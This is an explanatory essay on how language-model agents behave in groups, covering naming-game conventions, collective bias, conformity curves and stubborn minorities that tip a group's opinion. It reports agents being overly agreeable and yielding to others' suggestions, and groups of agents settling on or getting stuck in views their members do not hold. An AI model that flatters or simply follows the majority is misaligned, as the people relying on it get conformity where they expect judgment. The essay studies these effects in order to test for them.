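# How a language model's character shows in groups: effects that tests of a single agent miss

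## What a model's character is, and what testing one copy can show

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text, then trained further by its developer to answer questions and carry out tasks. An *agent* is one running copy of such a model, with its own prompt (the written instructions it starts from), memory and tools. Thousands of agents can run on the same model at once. Agents have begun to shop, search and post on social media for their owners, and they encounter one another while doing so.

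Some models agree more readily than others, take more risks, or follow instructions more literally. Each of these tendencies is a *trait*, and a model's *character* is the set of traits that stays stable across situations. Developers mostly look for character in one agent at a time, but when agents interact, the group may do something that no member showed any sign of when alone. This could be a limit of testing agents alone, or only of the tests now in use.

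*AI character is a big deal*, the newsletter version of MacAskill and Davidson's essay *The importance of AI character*, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026, gives a workable definition of character as a set of stable dispositions to behave in certain ways. These dispositions show, among other places, when an agent has to make an ethically weighty choice and the considerations conflict. Character need not resemble human personality. An AI that rigidly follows a fixed set of rules has a character too, so rule literalism (keeping to the wording of a rule even when that works against the rule's purpose) is as much a trait as agreeableness. The prompt and any filters on the output shape character along with the trained model, and "a collection of AIs working together as functionally one entity" can also have a character. Forethought does not explain how a collection's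 character would follow from the characters of its members, and the phrase fits a tightly run team better than a market or a town full of agents with separate aims.

*Character training* is the part of a model's training meant to give it chosen traits. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company first did this, with Claude 3. The model ranked its own answers by how well they fit a list of traits, and was then trained on those rankings. The intended traits included curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, and the examples all concern conversations with people. Anthropic wanted the traits to nudge the model's behaviour and did not want the model to treat them as strict rules. A trait in this sense makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so an agreeable model says yes more often than others but sometimes says no.

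### What a single-agent test records

A *single-agent test* gives questions or tasks to one agent with no other agents present. The easiest kind to run is a questionnaire borrowed from psychology. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), for instance, gave nine models seven such questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. The scores form a profile of each model based on its answers about itself.

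Such scores are poor evidence of how a model will act. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared what 11 models reported about themselves with what they did in four tasks. Scores on the Big Five, the standard inventory of broad human traits, predicted almost nothing. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction from the one theory predicted. Questions about the specific act a model was about to perform were much better predictors. Excluding the implicit bias task, their average correlation with what the model did was 0.40, about the same as for people. But those answers were still in the conversation when the model did the task. When the task came in a new conversation, the correlation collapsed for sycophancy. The sycophancy task was modelled on Solomon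 Asch's conformity experiments, in which a person hears others give a wrong answer before giving their own. An agent's readiness to yield to others is especially useful to know before putting it in a group, and here the models' self-reports did not predict it.

A better test has the model recommend a course of action. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, began with 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They kept the 155 that could bear on advice and turned each into scenarios in which a user must choose between two courses of action, one showing the trait and one going against it. Human raters removed the faulty scenarios, leaving 2,262. Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times in its own words, and a second model classified each answer by the course it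 recommended. The score is the share of the 20 answers that recommended the course showing the trait. If 13 of them advise a user to speak up, the model's assertiveness score in that scenario is 65%.

Where human annotators split evenly between the two courses of action, a model's repeated answers still agreed more than 90% of the time on average. A hundred agents on one model would therefore be far more alike than a hundred people, even before they interacted. Single answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time, so mixing models may restore less variety than one would hope.

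*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that a measured disposition describes a model only to the extent that it recurs across questions, framings and tasks. It should also recur when the model is among other agents. Yet *Human Values Matter* (2026) observes that much research on the values of language models still assumes that aligning individual models is enough.

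### Why a single-agent test can miss a group effect

The plainest reason is that the test never brings up other agents at all. What it leaves out is the *conditional response*, the probability that an agent acts in a certain way given what it is told other agents have done. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, write this for agents that decide whether to share a post as

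f(m, k) = P(share | m of the k accounts the agent follows have shared).

An ordinary test gives one number for the agent's willingness to share, but f has a value for each pair of m and k. The usual tests therefore leave a gap, which a tester could fill using a single agent. Baumann and Starnini, for example, described the other accounts in a prompt and asked each question 200 times, with no other agent running.

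Interaction can also enlarge a difference that is too small to notice in one agent. In an invented example, a model choosing alone between two names, A and B, picks A 52% of the time. Twenty answers are too few to distinguish this from a coin toss; doing so with any confidence would take roughly 2,500. Suppose 10,000 agents running on this model form a group. Each starts with its own pick, so about 52% hold A. In every later round, each agent looks at three others chosen at random and adopts the name that most of them hold. If a share p of the group holds A, the expected share in the next round is 3p² − 2p³, the chance that at least two of three random agents hold it. The expected share rises slowly at first, from 52% to 53% and then 54.5%, but it reaches 60% in the fourth round, 80% in the seventh and 99.8% in the tenth.

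We can predict very little of this from the 52% alone. If each agent copies in only half of its turns and otherwise picks as if it were alone, the group settles at about 54%, only slightly above 52%. The usual test gives these agents the same score as agents that copy in every turn, because the two kinds differ only in their conditional response. If the agents copy in every turn but the group has only a hundred members, chance will put B ahead at the start about three times in ten. Copying will then usually carry everyone to B, even though the model they all run on leans the other way.

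Real agents show both forces, though less neatly. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a hundred pairs of opposed opinions. They found that an agent's choice combined a pull towards the majority with a leaning of its own. Some groups stayed at the opinion that their members leaned against when alone. De Marzo and colleagues class this with failures "invisible to component-level evaluation", which is fair if the evaluation measures only the leaning. They also measured the pull, and used both measurements to calculate which groups were at risk.

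Finally, the outcome may depend on which other agents are present. A group is *homogeneous* if all its agents run on the same model and *mixed* if they run on different ones. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns side by side for 15 days, four homogeneous and one mixed. Agents on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town, though there was only one town of each makeup, so chance may have contributed. Part of such an effect could also come from an unchanged conditional response to different neighbours, and a tester who had measured that response could predict that part. The rest is harder to predict, because if an agent reacts to its neighbours' manner, such as their threats or long speeches, the tester has to guess in advance which neighbours it will have.

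### The same problem in people, and a first town of agents

Social scientists met this difficulty long before there were language models. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) scattered two kinds of counter at random over a board. Any counter with fewer than half its neighbours of its own kind moved to the nearest free square where at least half were. At the start, about half of the average counter's neighbours were of its own kind. When the moving stopped, the figure was four-fifths for one kind and five-sixths for the other, though the rule required only half. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, applied the idea to any choice between two acts. Each person joins in once a certain number of others have, and that number is the person's threshold. In a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person breaks a window, which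 brings in the second, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, only one person riots, although the average threshold has barely changed. A threshold is the simplest kind of conditional response, since it jumps from never to always at a single point. People's thresholds are hard to measure, and outside small experiments researchers have to infer them from what crowds and networks did. Baumann and Starnini point out that researchers can query an agent directly, as often as they like.

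Park, Morris and colleagues opened this line of work for language models with *Generative Agents* (2023). They filled Smallville, a small game-like town, with 25 agents running on a version of ChatGPT that is now very old. In one evaluation, they interviewed agents individually about their memories and plans, and 100 people ranked the answers for believability. In the other, they watched the town for two days of game time. News of a Valentine's Day party spread from one agent to 13, and five of the 12 invited agents came. The agents were also too agreeable. Isabella, who was hosting the party, received many suggestions from the others, including a Shakespeare reading, and rarely said no. Over time she adopted their interests and even professed a keen interest in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, though they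 didn't run a model without it for comparison. The interviews tested recall and believability, and an agent can do well on both while agreeing to everything its neighbours propose.

### Default, trained and prompted traits

"This model is agreeable" can mean three things. It may describe the model's default behaviour, which is how it acts when nobody has asked for a particular personality. It may mean that a developer deliberately trained the model to be agreeable. Or it may mean only that an experimenter wrote "you are very agreeable" into the prompt.

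These differ in practice. According to the summary of earlier work in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a pretrained model can simulate many personas, and later training selects one, a helpful and harmless assistant, as the default. The model can still produce the others. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a trait may score low under the default prompt and high as soon as a prompt requests it, so a customer may be able to bring out a trait with a paragraph of instructions even when its default score is reassuring. A quirk that a developer trains into one persona can also surface throughout the deployed model, according to *The Persona Hierarchy Model*.

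Prompted traits may affect behaviour less than their wording suggests. Kocielnik and colleagues found that persona prompts made a model's reports about itself more consistent across conversations but did not make its behaviour match those reports. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a finding that the story framing a task explains several times more of the variation in behaviour than the assigned persona does, and that the persona effects that carry over from one story to another come from descriptions whose words correspond to actions. An experiment with fifty agents described as agreeable in their prompts is therefore good evidence about the effect of that description in those prompts. It does not establish whether fifty agents on a model trained to be agreeable would behave the same way, and few experimenters can afford to train a model to find out.

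The cases that follow include all three kinds of trait, and a result for one kind is at most weak evidence about the others. For each case, the questions are what the single agent showed, what the group did, and whether testing the single agent could have predicted the group's behavior, either with the test that was run or with a better one.

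## The naming game: neutral models whose groups settle on one word

In the naming game, players have to agree on a word. Luc Steels introduced the game in the 1990s to study how a shared vocabulary can arise with nobody in charge, and social scientists have since run versions of it with people. No word is better than any other, so if groups keep settling on the same one, the reason must be something about the players or the set-up.

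Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. A program draws two agents at random from the group, and each picks a word from the same pool without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50. Each agent then sees its partner's word, and the program draws another pair. Before each choice, an agent's prompt lists both words and the points from only its last five interactions. The program reshuffles the pool every time it shows it to an agent, so no word has the advantage of always being listed first.

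The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the agent chooses what Player 1 should pick. The agent therefore has a reason to match its partner. Because the prompt never mentions a group, the agent has no reason to care whether the whole group agrees.

### Even first choices, lopsided groups

Flint Ashery and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024. Groups of 24 agents with a pool of ten letters still settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2. A round is as many interactions as the group has agents. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, at about the same speed.

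A group has a *collective bias* when it tends to settle on one option more than its members' separate preferences explain. Agreement alone does not show this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups settled on A, but single agents already preferred A overwhelmingly, so testing one agent would have predicted the result. To test whether a bias could appear without such a preference, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the pool to two letters, Q and M. They had agents with empty memories choose thousands of times, and no model's first choices differed from an even split by more than chance would explain. Then they ran 40 groups of 24 agents with each model.

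They also measured how firmly a group held its convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added some *committed* agents, which always pick the other letter. The *tipping point* is the smallest number of committed agents that switches the whole group to the other letter.

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups (of 40) that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
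|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The bias is clear in the three Llama models but uncertain in Claude. Claude's groups split 26 to 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both words were equally likely. Claude's two conventions were also equally easy to overturn. Llama 3's bias is the hardest to explain by first choices, because all 40 groups ended on M even though its agents, when alone, leaned towards Q if they leaned at all.

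In experiments with people, the tipping point was about a quarter of the group. In the model groups, it ranged from one agent in 48 to two-thirds of the group. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to an agent's third choice. The first choice was close to even. At the second, an agent nearly always repeated a word that had matched and nearly always switched to its partner's word after a mismatch, so the two letters stayed about equally common. At the third, an agent that had picked Q and met M, and then picked M and met Q, picked M 55% of the time. If we swap the letters in that history, an agent that treated them alike would pick Q 55% of the time, but Llama 3.1 picked Q only 15% of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, agents picked M 56% of the time at the third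 choice. Copying then widened M's lead, because agents that meet M more often also match on M more often, and they stay with a word that has matched.

So the agents were neutral only while their memories were empty. They were already disposed to favour M once they had interactions to remember. A tester could have found this bias in a single agent by writing two invented interactions into its prompt.

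Such a lean can also arise without the training that shapes a model's character. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had not trained to follow instructions. They searched for a pair of random strings between which it had no preference, but by the second choice it already favoured one by 63% to 37%.

### A bias amplified, created or reversed

In August 2026 the same research group published a larger study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as *man* and *woman*. They tested Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1. For each model and word pair, they simulated 1,000 groups of 24 agents, all running that model.

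The groups departed from their members in three ways, and both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o showed all of them:

- **Amplified.** Given *American* and *Mexican*, single agents leaned towards *Mexican*, and groups settled on it more often than single agents chose it.
- **Created.** Given *White* and *African*, single agents had no preference, and groups favoured *African*.
- **Reversed.** Given *straight* and *gay*, single agents leaned towards *straight*, and groups favoured *gay*.

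Theory predicts that a group will amplify a bias its members already have. In the standard simulation of the naming game, players with a fixed lean towards one word end up agreeing on that word more often than you would expect from the lean alone. The simulation never creates or reverses a bias, because that requires an agent's lean to change with what it remembers.

Models with similar first choices can also form groups that favour different words. When alone, all four models had nearly the same preference between *her* and *his*, but groups running QwQ-32B or Phi-4 favoured *her*, while groups running GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 favoured *his*.

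Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" in their paper's title more narrowly than the word suggests, to mean a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on. They say this gap is internal to the coordination task and does not directly correspond to a departure from human values. Quadir, who wrote about the study for City St George's, University of London, repeats the point. The words in the game refer to nothing, so a group that always settles on *African* has expressed no view about anyone. The preference that a group reverses is also only a first pick between two words with the same payoff. The way the bias arises might still carry over to more important decisions.

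### How many agents it takes

Most studies compare one agent with a group of one fixed size. Flint and colleagues varied the size and found that, for every model and word pair, larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between *White* and *African*, 59.9% of runs ended on *African* in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100 and 100% in groups of 1,000.

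The difference comes from chance, which matters more in small groups. In a group of three, the first few picks largely decide which word wins, because whichever word gets ahead soon fills every agent's memory. In a group of 1,000, random runs toward one word cancel out runs toward the other, so the small, consistent bias in the agents' conditional responses can gradually decide the outcome. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. It was two agents for Llama 3.1 with *short* and *tall*, and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with *Black* and *White*.

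Group size can also change the kind of bias. Llama 3.1's reversal from *straight* to *gay* appears only in groups of six or more. A developer who tested only groups of five would have wrongly concluded that groups share their members' preference.

In an exception to this pattern, large Llama 3.1 groups often failed to agree when choosing between *old* and *young* or between *less* and *more*. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed biases that single agents lacked, and these biases grew with group size, but it is not known whether reversal also occurs in that version.

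### From a table of probabilities to a large group

Running thousands of agents through hundreds of rounds would take far too many calls to a language model, so Flint and colleagues made all the calls in advance. A memory of up to five interactions, each consisting of the agent's own word and its partner's, can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different states. For each state they wrote out the prompt and recorded the scores that the model assigned to possible next words. They kept the scores of the two words in play and converted them into probabilities:

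P(i) = e^(wᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ/T)

Here wᵢ is the score of word i, and T is the temperature, which is 0.5. A higher temperature makes a model's answers more random. During the simulation, an agent looks up its current memory in the resulting table and draws a word according to the probabilities there, without running a language model.

This shortcut is accurate. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the study under the same title, compared the table with 1,000 written answers for each of 64 memory states. The answers differed significantly from the table in four states, about as many as chance would produce. In the three cases they compared, groups of live agents also settled on each word about as often as simulated groups did.

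For very large groups, even the simulation is unnecessary. *Mean-field theory* replaces each agent's many contacts with the average state of the group. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. The share then changes over time as

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

The term −x_k removes the agents now in state k, because every interaction rewrites the memory of those who take part. The double sum adds the agents that arrive in state k. In it, xᵢxⱼ is the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that this meeting leaves the first agent in state k. (If an agent's memory comes out unchanged, the sum puts back what the first term took away.)

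P_k(i, j) can be calculated directly from the table. Let q(i) be the probability that an agent in state i picks the first word. An agent in state i and its partner in state j both pick the first word with probability q(i)q(j). The agent in state i then adds "first word, first word" to its memory and drops its oldest interaction if the memory was full. If the result is state k, then P_k(i, j) = q(i)q(j). If the agent picks the first word and its partner picks the second, the probability is q(i)(1 − q(j)), and the other two outcomes work the same way. P_k(i, j) is zero for any state k that one meeting cannot produce.

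The equation is easier to follow if we suppose that memory holds only one interaction. For the state "I picked M and so did my partner", the double sum becomes m², where m is the chance that a randomly drawn agent picks M. If m is 60%, 36% of agents come out of their next interaction with that memory, so the share in that state rises if it is below 36% and falls if it is above.

The group stops changing when the two parts of the equation balance for every k, which nearly always means that every memory is full of the same word. Flint and colleagues then worked out whether each of these end states is stable, meaning that a group nudged slightly away from it returns. For most models and word pairs, agreement on the favoured word is stable, and for some of these agreement on the other word is too. When both are stable, the outcome depends on the starting point. All groups start with empty memories,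 and in a very large group luck averages out, so every run reaches the same word. In a small group, luck can lead a run to the other word. For Llama 3.1 with *less* and *more*, neither end state is stable, which is why large groups never settle.

The researchers predicted the group's word, the effect of group size and the failures to agree from a table of one agent's answers to prompts, collected with no other agent running. Their method therefore refutes the general claim, which Quadir attributes to them, that "no amount of single-agent evaluation" will reveal such outcomes, though the claim is true of an evaluation that looks only at first choices.

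The table has to be detailed, and someone has to run the simulation or solve the equation. For Llama 3.1, a forecast based only on the second choice would have been Q, since M was at 48.7% at that point, but the groups settled on M.

Coarser measurements can be badly misleading. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a version in which each agent keeps a list of words and answers yes or no when a partner proposes one. A yes makes both agents drop every other word. They described each model by how often it says yes to a word already on its list and how often it says yes to a word that is not. The small model Phi-3 accepted about 75% of the words it already had at the lowest temperature, but only 30% at the highest. Even though their agents accepted these words less often, the high-temperature groups came close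 to a single word within about 10,000 interactions, while the low-temperature groups still had not agreed after 175,000. The low-temperature agents had accumulated more than 30 words each, and the two acceptance rates don't account for the length of the list.

### The data-leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the 2025 experiments show conventions emerging. Language models were trained on the literature on coordination games, so they may be re-enacting the agreement that players in such games are known to reach. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a word that had matched. Many also predicted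 that play would converge, though the models did less well on this question. Barrie and Törnberg argue that if agents that form a convention behave the same as agents that re-enact one, we cannot use the experiment to tell them apart.

They also object to a rule in the code that reduces an agent's options to the last word that matched, which makes later matches on that word more likely. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game. The 2026 simulations don't use it. Each new interaction replaces only the oldest one in an agent's memory, and groups still agree and still favour one word.

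In their reply on leakage, Flint Ashery and colleagues first report asking eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. The models always answered one player. An agent following textbook advice for two players would lock in the first word that matched. In a group, different pairs match on different words first, so agents that did this would never all agree. The researchers also argue that a player following a script should stay with an established convention. In the experiments, however, a committed minority could overturn one, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even without committed agents.

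These arguments are a stronger defence of the collective bias than of agreement itself. No textbook on coordination games recommends M over Q, so remembered research can hardly explain why M wins, but it could explain part of the agents' readiness to copy. The origin of that readiness matters little for forecasting a group, since an agent that copies because of something it read will also copy when tested alone. It matters more outside the game, because a habit that depends on recognising a coordination game may vanish when agents are choosing a supplier or a file format.

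Giving agents a history that contradicts the textbook result can show whether they are recalling that result or responding to the history. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, did this with a different game, in which agents sorted into arbitrary groups share out points. People in such experiments typically favour their own group. When the history in the prompt showed an agent's group favouring the other group, all 15 OpenAI models also favoured the other group, including the recent GPT-6 Astra. In live play, Astra had split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Live play had not revealed its readiness to follow a group because no group of Astra agents ever developed a habit to follow.

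Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, examined a simpler explanation for agreement, that copies of one model reading the same list may pick the same name from the start. Twelve downloadable models played in groups of 24 with ten names, and ten of the twelve formed conventions. When every agent saw the names in the same order, the agents seemed hardly to negotiate. When each agent saw the names in its own order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. That was still at least twice as fast as the standard simulation, and Bin Tareaf attributes the speed to a preference for certain names that all copies share. An ordinary test of one agent would detect such a preference. But the preference cannot explain the results with Q and M, where the list was already shuffled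 and the first choices were evenly split.

### Newer models

The models in the 2025 and 2026 studies are now old. GPT-4o came out in 2024. Even *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, which appeared in October 2026, reuses the word probabilities that Flint and colleagues took from the same four models.

Bin Tareaf's twelve models are also small or old, the newest being Alibaba's Qwen3 series from 2025, but the results show that tipping points vary across many more models than the original four. With seven of the models, groups changed their convention when committed agents made up between 20% and 40% of the group, while groups running two others kept theirs even at 40%. The prompt mattered as much as the model. Groups of agents running a small version of Llama 3.1 never formed a convention with the default prompt, but always did when the prompt described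 them as self-interested. Groups running Phi-3 formed one in 90% of runs, but in none when the prompt described the agent's persona in a table instead of a sentence.

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models closer to today's, but under different rules. Agents earned no points. One agent named a label, only the listener remembered it, and each agent's memory held 20 labels. In groups of 24 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents choosing among three meaningless labels, every run started with empty memories. Each label won some of the runs, and Minegishi and colleagues attributed the winner to chance. At this group size, Haiku's outcome was much less predictable than Llama 3.1's convergence on M, though the different rules prevent a direct comparison. These experiments did not test whether current models would create or reverse a bias under the original rules.

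Minegishi and colleagues focused on mixed groups. They combined a large, a medium and a small model from one family, with eight agents of each, and filled the memories of each model's agents with a different label. In all seven families they tried, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini, the most capable model's label won most often. With only two models, the larger one's label won 67% of runs for GPT-5 and 81% for Claude 5. When they combined three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, so no model clearly dominated.

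Minegishi and colleagues again explain the result by a conditional response. An agent may name each label as often as the label occurs in its memory, or it may exaggerate and name the most common one more often than that. In the model families where they could estimate this tendency, larger models exaggerated more, so other agents' labels swayed them less while their own kept spreading. The estimates came from the group runs themselves, but a tester could try measuring the tendency in one agent at a time, with invented memories, and using it to predict the winner before the game begins.

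## Conformity: groups held in an opinion their members would not choose

Whether a group settles on Q or M makes no difference to anyone, but it would matter more if groups settled on opinions in the same way, against the view their members lean towards. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested for this with nine models and a hundred pairs of opposed opinions, including gun control versus gun rights, open versus closed borders, and coffee versus tea.

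Each group consisted of 50 agents running on the same model. At every step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 with the opinion each supported, and asked which of the two opinions it wanted to support. The prompt contained no arguments or record of earlier steps, and it did not mention the agent's own current opinion. The program also shuffled the list and renamed the agents each time, so no agent could build a reputation. The answer could depend only on how many agents supported each opinion and on the model's own preference between them.

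### Two numbers for each model and question

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had already used this procedure with options that gave no reason to prefer either. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every run, and agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nearly every model, a single number described how strongly an agent followed the majority. Opinions require a second number, because a model often has a view of its own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues fitted this curve to the agents' answers:

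P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P(m) is the probability that an agent picks opinion A. The balance of opinion, m, is the share of the group holding A minus the share holding B, so it runs from −1 (all B) through 0 (an even split) to +1 (all A). The tanh function is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1, which keeps P between 0 and 1.

The *conformity* β sets how steeply the answer follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses A or B with equal probability, and at a very high β a small change in the majority can turn a near-certain B into a near-certain A. The model's own *leaning*, h, is in the same units as m. An agent with h = 0.2 leans towards A and is undecided only when m = −0.2 (40% of the group hold A and 60% hold B). Each model has its own β and h for each pair of opinions.

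People's opinions can follow a similar curve. Achitouv and Chavalarias (2026), in *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*, found that an equation of the same kind describes how people changed sides during a year of Twitter debate about climate change, once it includes a term for their tendency to keep their current view.

### When a group can get stuck

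Suppose the model leans towards A, so h is positive. The group stops moving when the share of agents holding A equals the probability that the next agent picks A. That share is ½(m + 1), and setting it equal to P(m) gives

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

On a graph, the right-hand side is an S-shaped curve and the left-hand side is a straight diagonal line. Where the curve lies above the line, the group drifts towards A, and where it lies below, towards B. If the curve is steep enough and h is small, the two cross three times. The top crossing is near-agreement on A and the bottom one is near-agreement on B, and both are stable. The middle crossing is unstable, so a group just above it moves up to A and a group just below it moves down to B.

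A stronger leaning shifts the curve so that the two lower crossings move towards each other. At some value of h they meet, and beyond it they are gone, so the group can no longer stay at B. Where they meet, the curve only touches the line, which means that its slope there is 1, like the line's. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]). At a crossing the tanh equals m, so this is β(1 − m²), and setting it to 1 gives m = −s, where s = √(1 − 1/β). Putting −s back into the equation for m gives −s = tanh[β(h − s)], and solving for h gives the boundary:

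h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

The function artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group can get stuck in the opinion its members lean against if β is above 1 and their leaning is weaker than h_c. If β is 1 or less, the group can't get stuck this way, because the curve is never steep enough to cross the line three times.

The table works this out for three invented models that all lean towards A.

| Conformity β | Leaning h | Picks A when the others are evenly split | Boundary h_c | A group that starts out all on B |
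|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 65% | 0.138 | recovers, and ends with 97% on A |
| 2 | 0.2 | 69% | 0.266 | stays, with about 6% on A |
| 1.25 | 0.32 | 69% | 0.062 | recovers |

The first two models have the same leaning. When told that opinion is evenly divided, the second model picks the favoured view 69% of the time and the first 65%. The second would therefore look slightly more reliable to a tester, even though its group is the one that can get stuck. On an even split, how often a model picks the favoured view depends only on the product of β and h, so higher conformity makes a leaning look stronger. The third model has the same product as the second and so gives the same result on an even split, but its group recovers.

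One more question to the same agent distinguishes the last two models. By the formula, the logarithm of the odds of picking A equals 2β(m + h), a straight line in m. Told that 80% of the others hold B (m = −0.6), the second model still picks A 17% of the time and the third 33%. For the second model, the log-odds fall from 0.8 to −1.6 as m falls by 0.6, so 2β is 4, which makes β 2 and h 0.2. A real tester would ask about more than two balances and repeat each question many times.

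The derivation assumes a very large group. In a smaller one, chance can push the share of agents holding A past the tipping point, which is about 28% for the second model. With 50 such agents, the formula implies that a stuck group would escape after an average of about 150 updates per agent. With 500, the wait would be so long that the group would in practice never escape. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applies the same equation to debates, which typically have three to ten agents. At that size the sharp boundary becomes gradual, and mixing different kinds of agents in a debate blurs it further.

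### What the nine models did

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where a group can get stuck. The figure was about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Within each of the three families that De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues compared, the larger model had the higher β for most pairs, though the difference was large only in Qwen2.5. This suggests the problem may grow as models improve. But all nine models are well behind today's best, and those that can reason before answering did so minimally or not at all. It is unknown whether a model that thinks the question through would follow the list more or less closely.

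These percentages come from comparing each fitted β and h with the boundary. As a check, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added stubborn agents, the counterpart of the committed agents in the naming game, to live groups and recorded how many it took to flip the rest. The observed numbers clustered around the theory's predictions from β and h. This is good evidence that, in this set-up, the group's behaviour can be forecast from just two numbers about one agent.

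The values of β and h depend on the prompt as well as the model. With five different introductions to the same list, the answers always followed the S-shaped curve, but β and h shifted enough that a pair could fall inside the boundary with one wording and outside it with another. Varying the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 changed little.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues also varied the number of agents from 20 to 500, with three models and three pairs of opinions. In larger groups, conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the leaning tended to weaken, perhaps because a longer list of other agents gives the model's own view less influence. Larger groups would then be at least as easy to trap. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, however, had found that conformity fell as groups grew for most of the older models they tested. Groups of GPT-4o agents, for example, could agree reliably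 only up to about 80 members. A tester should therefore measure β with a list as long as the one the agents will see in use.

### Stubborn agents, and a memory that no agent has

Stubborn agents' influence on a group can last after they leave. In one run, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones that were choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The ordinary agents adopted the stubborn agents' opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents had left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its earlier opinion even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents. According to the theory, the results differ because the first pair lies inside the boundary, where both opinions are stable, and the second lies outside it.

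De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues then changed the pressure gradually, from 30 stubborn agents on one side down to none, up to 30 on the other side, and back again. With Gemma 3 27B and the first pair of opinions, the group switched later than one would expect from the balance of pressure, in both directions. Over a range of intermediate pressures, two groups with the same model, prompt and stubborn agents could therefore hold opposite opinions, depending on which side had pressed them earlier.

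None of the agents remembered that earlier pressure. Its effect lasted only through their current opinions, because each agent that updated read the list of those opinions and usually repeated the majority's. The cause would be hard to find afterwards, because an investigator who queried any single agent without the list would find nothing wrong with it, and the agents that caused the change might be gone.

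The same equation gives the number of stubborn agents needed to tip a group. If there are z of them for every ordinary agent, all on side B, an ordinary agent sees a balance of (m − z)/(1 + z) in place of m. For the second invented model, with β = 2 and h = 0.2, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to push a group of 50 from A to B. The group stays on B after they leave, but three stubborn agents on side A are enough to bring it back because the model already leans toward A. In some of the real pairs, a stubborn minority of under 10% could tip the group.

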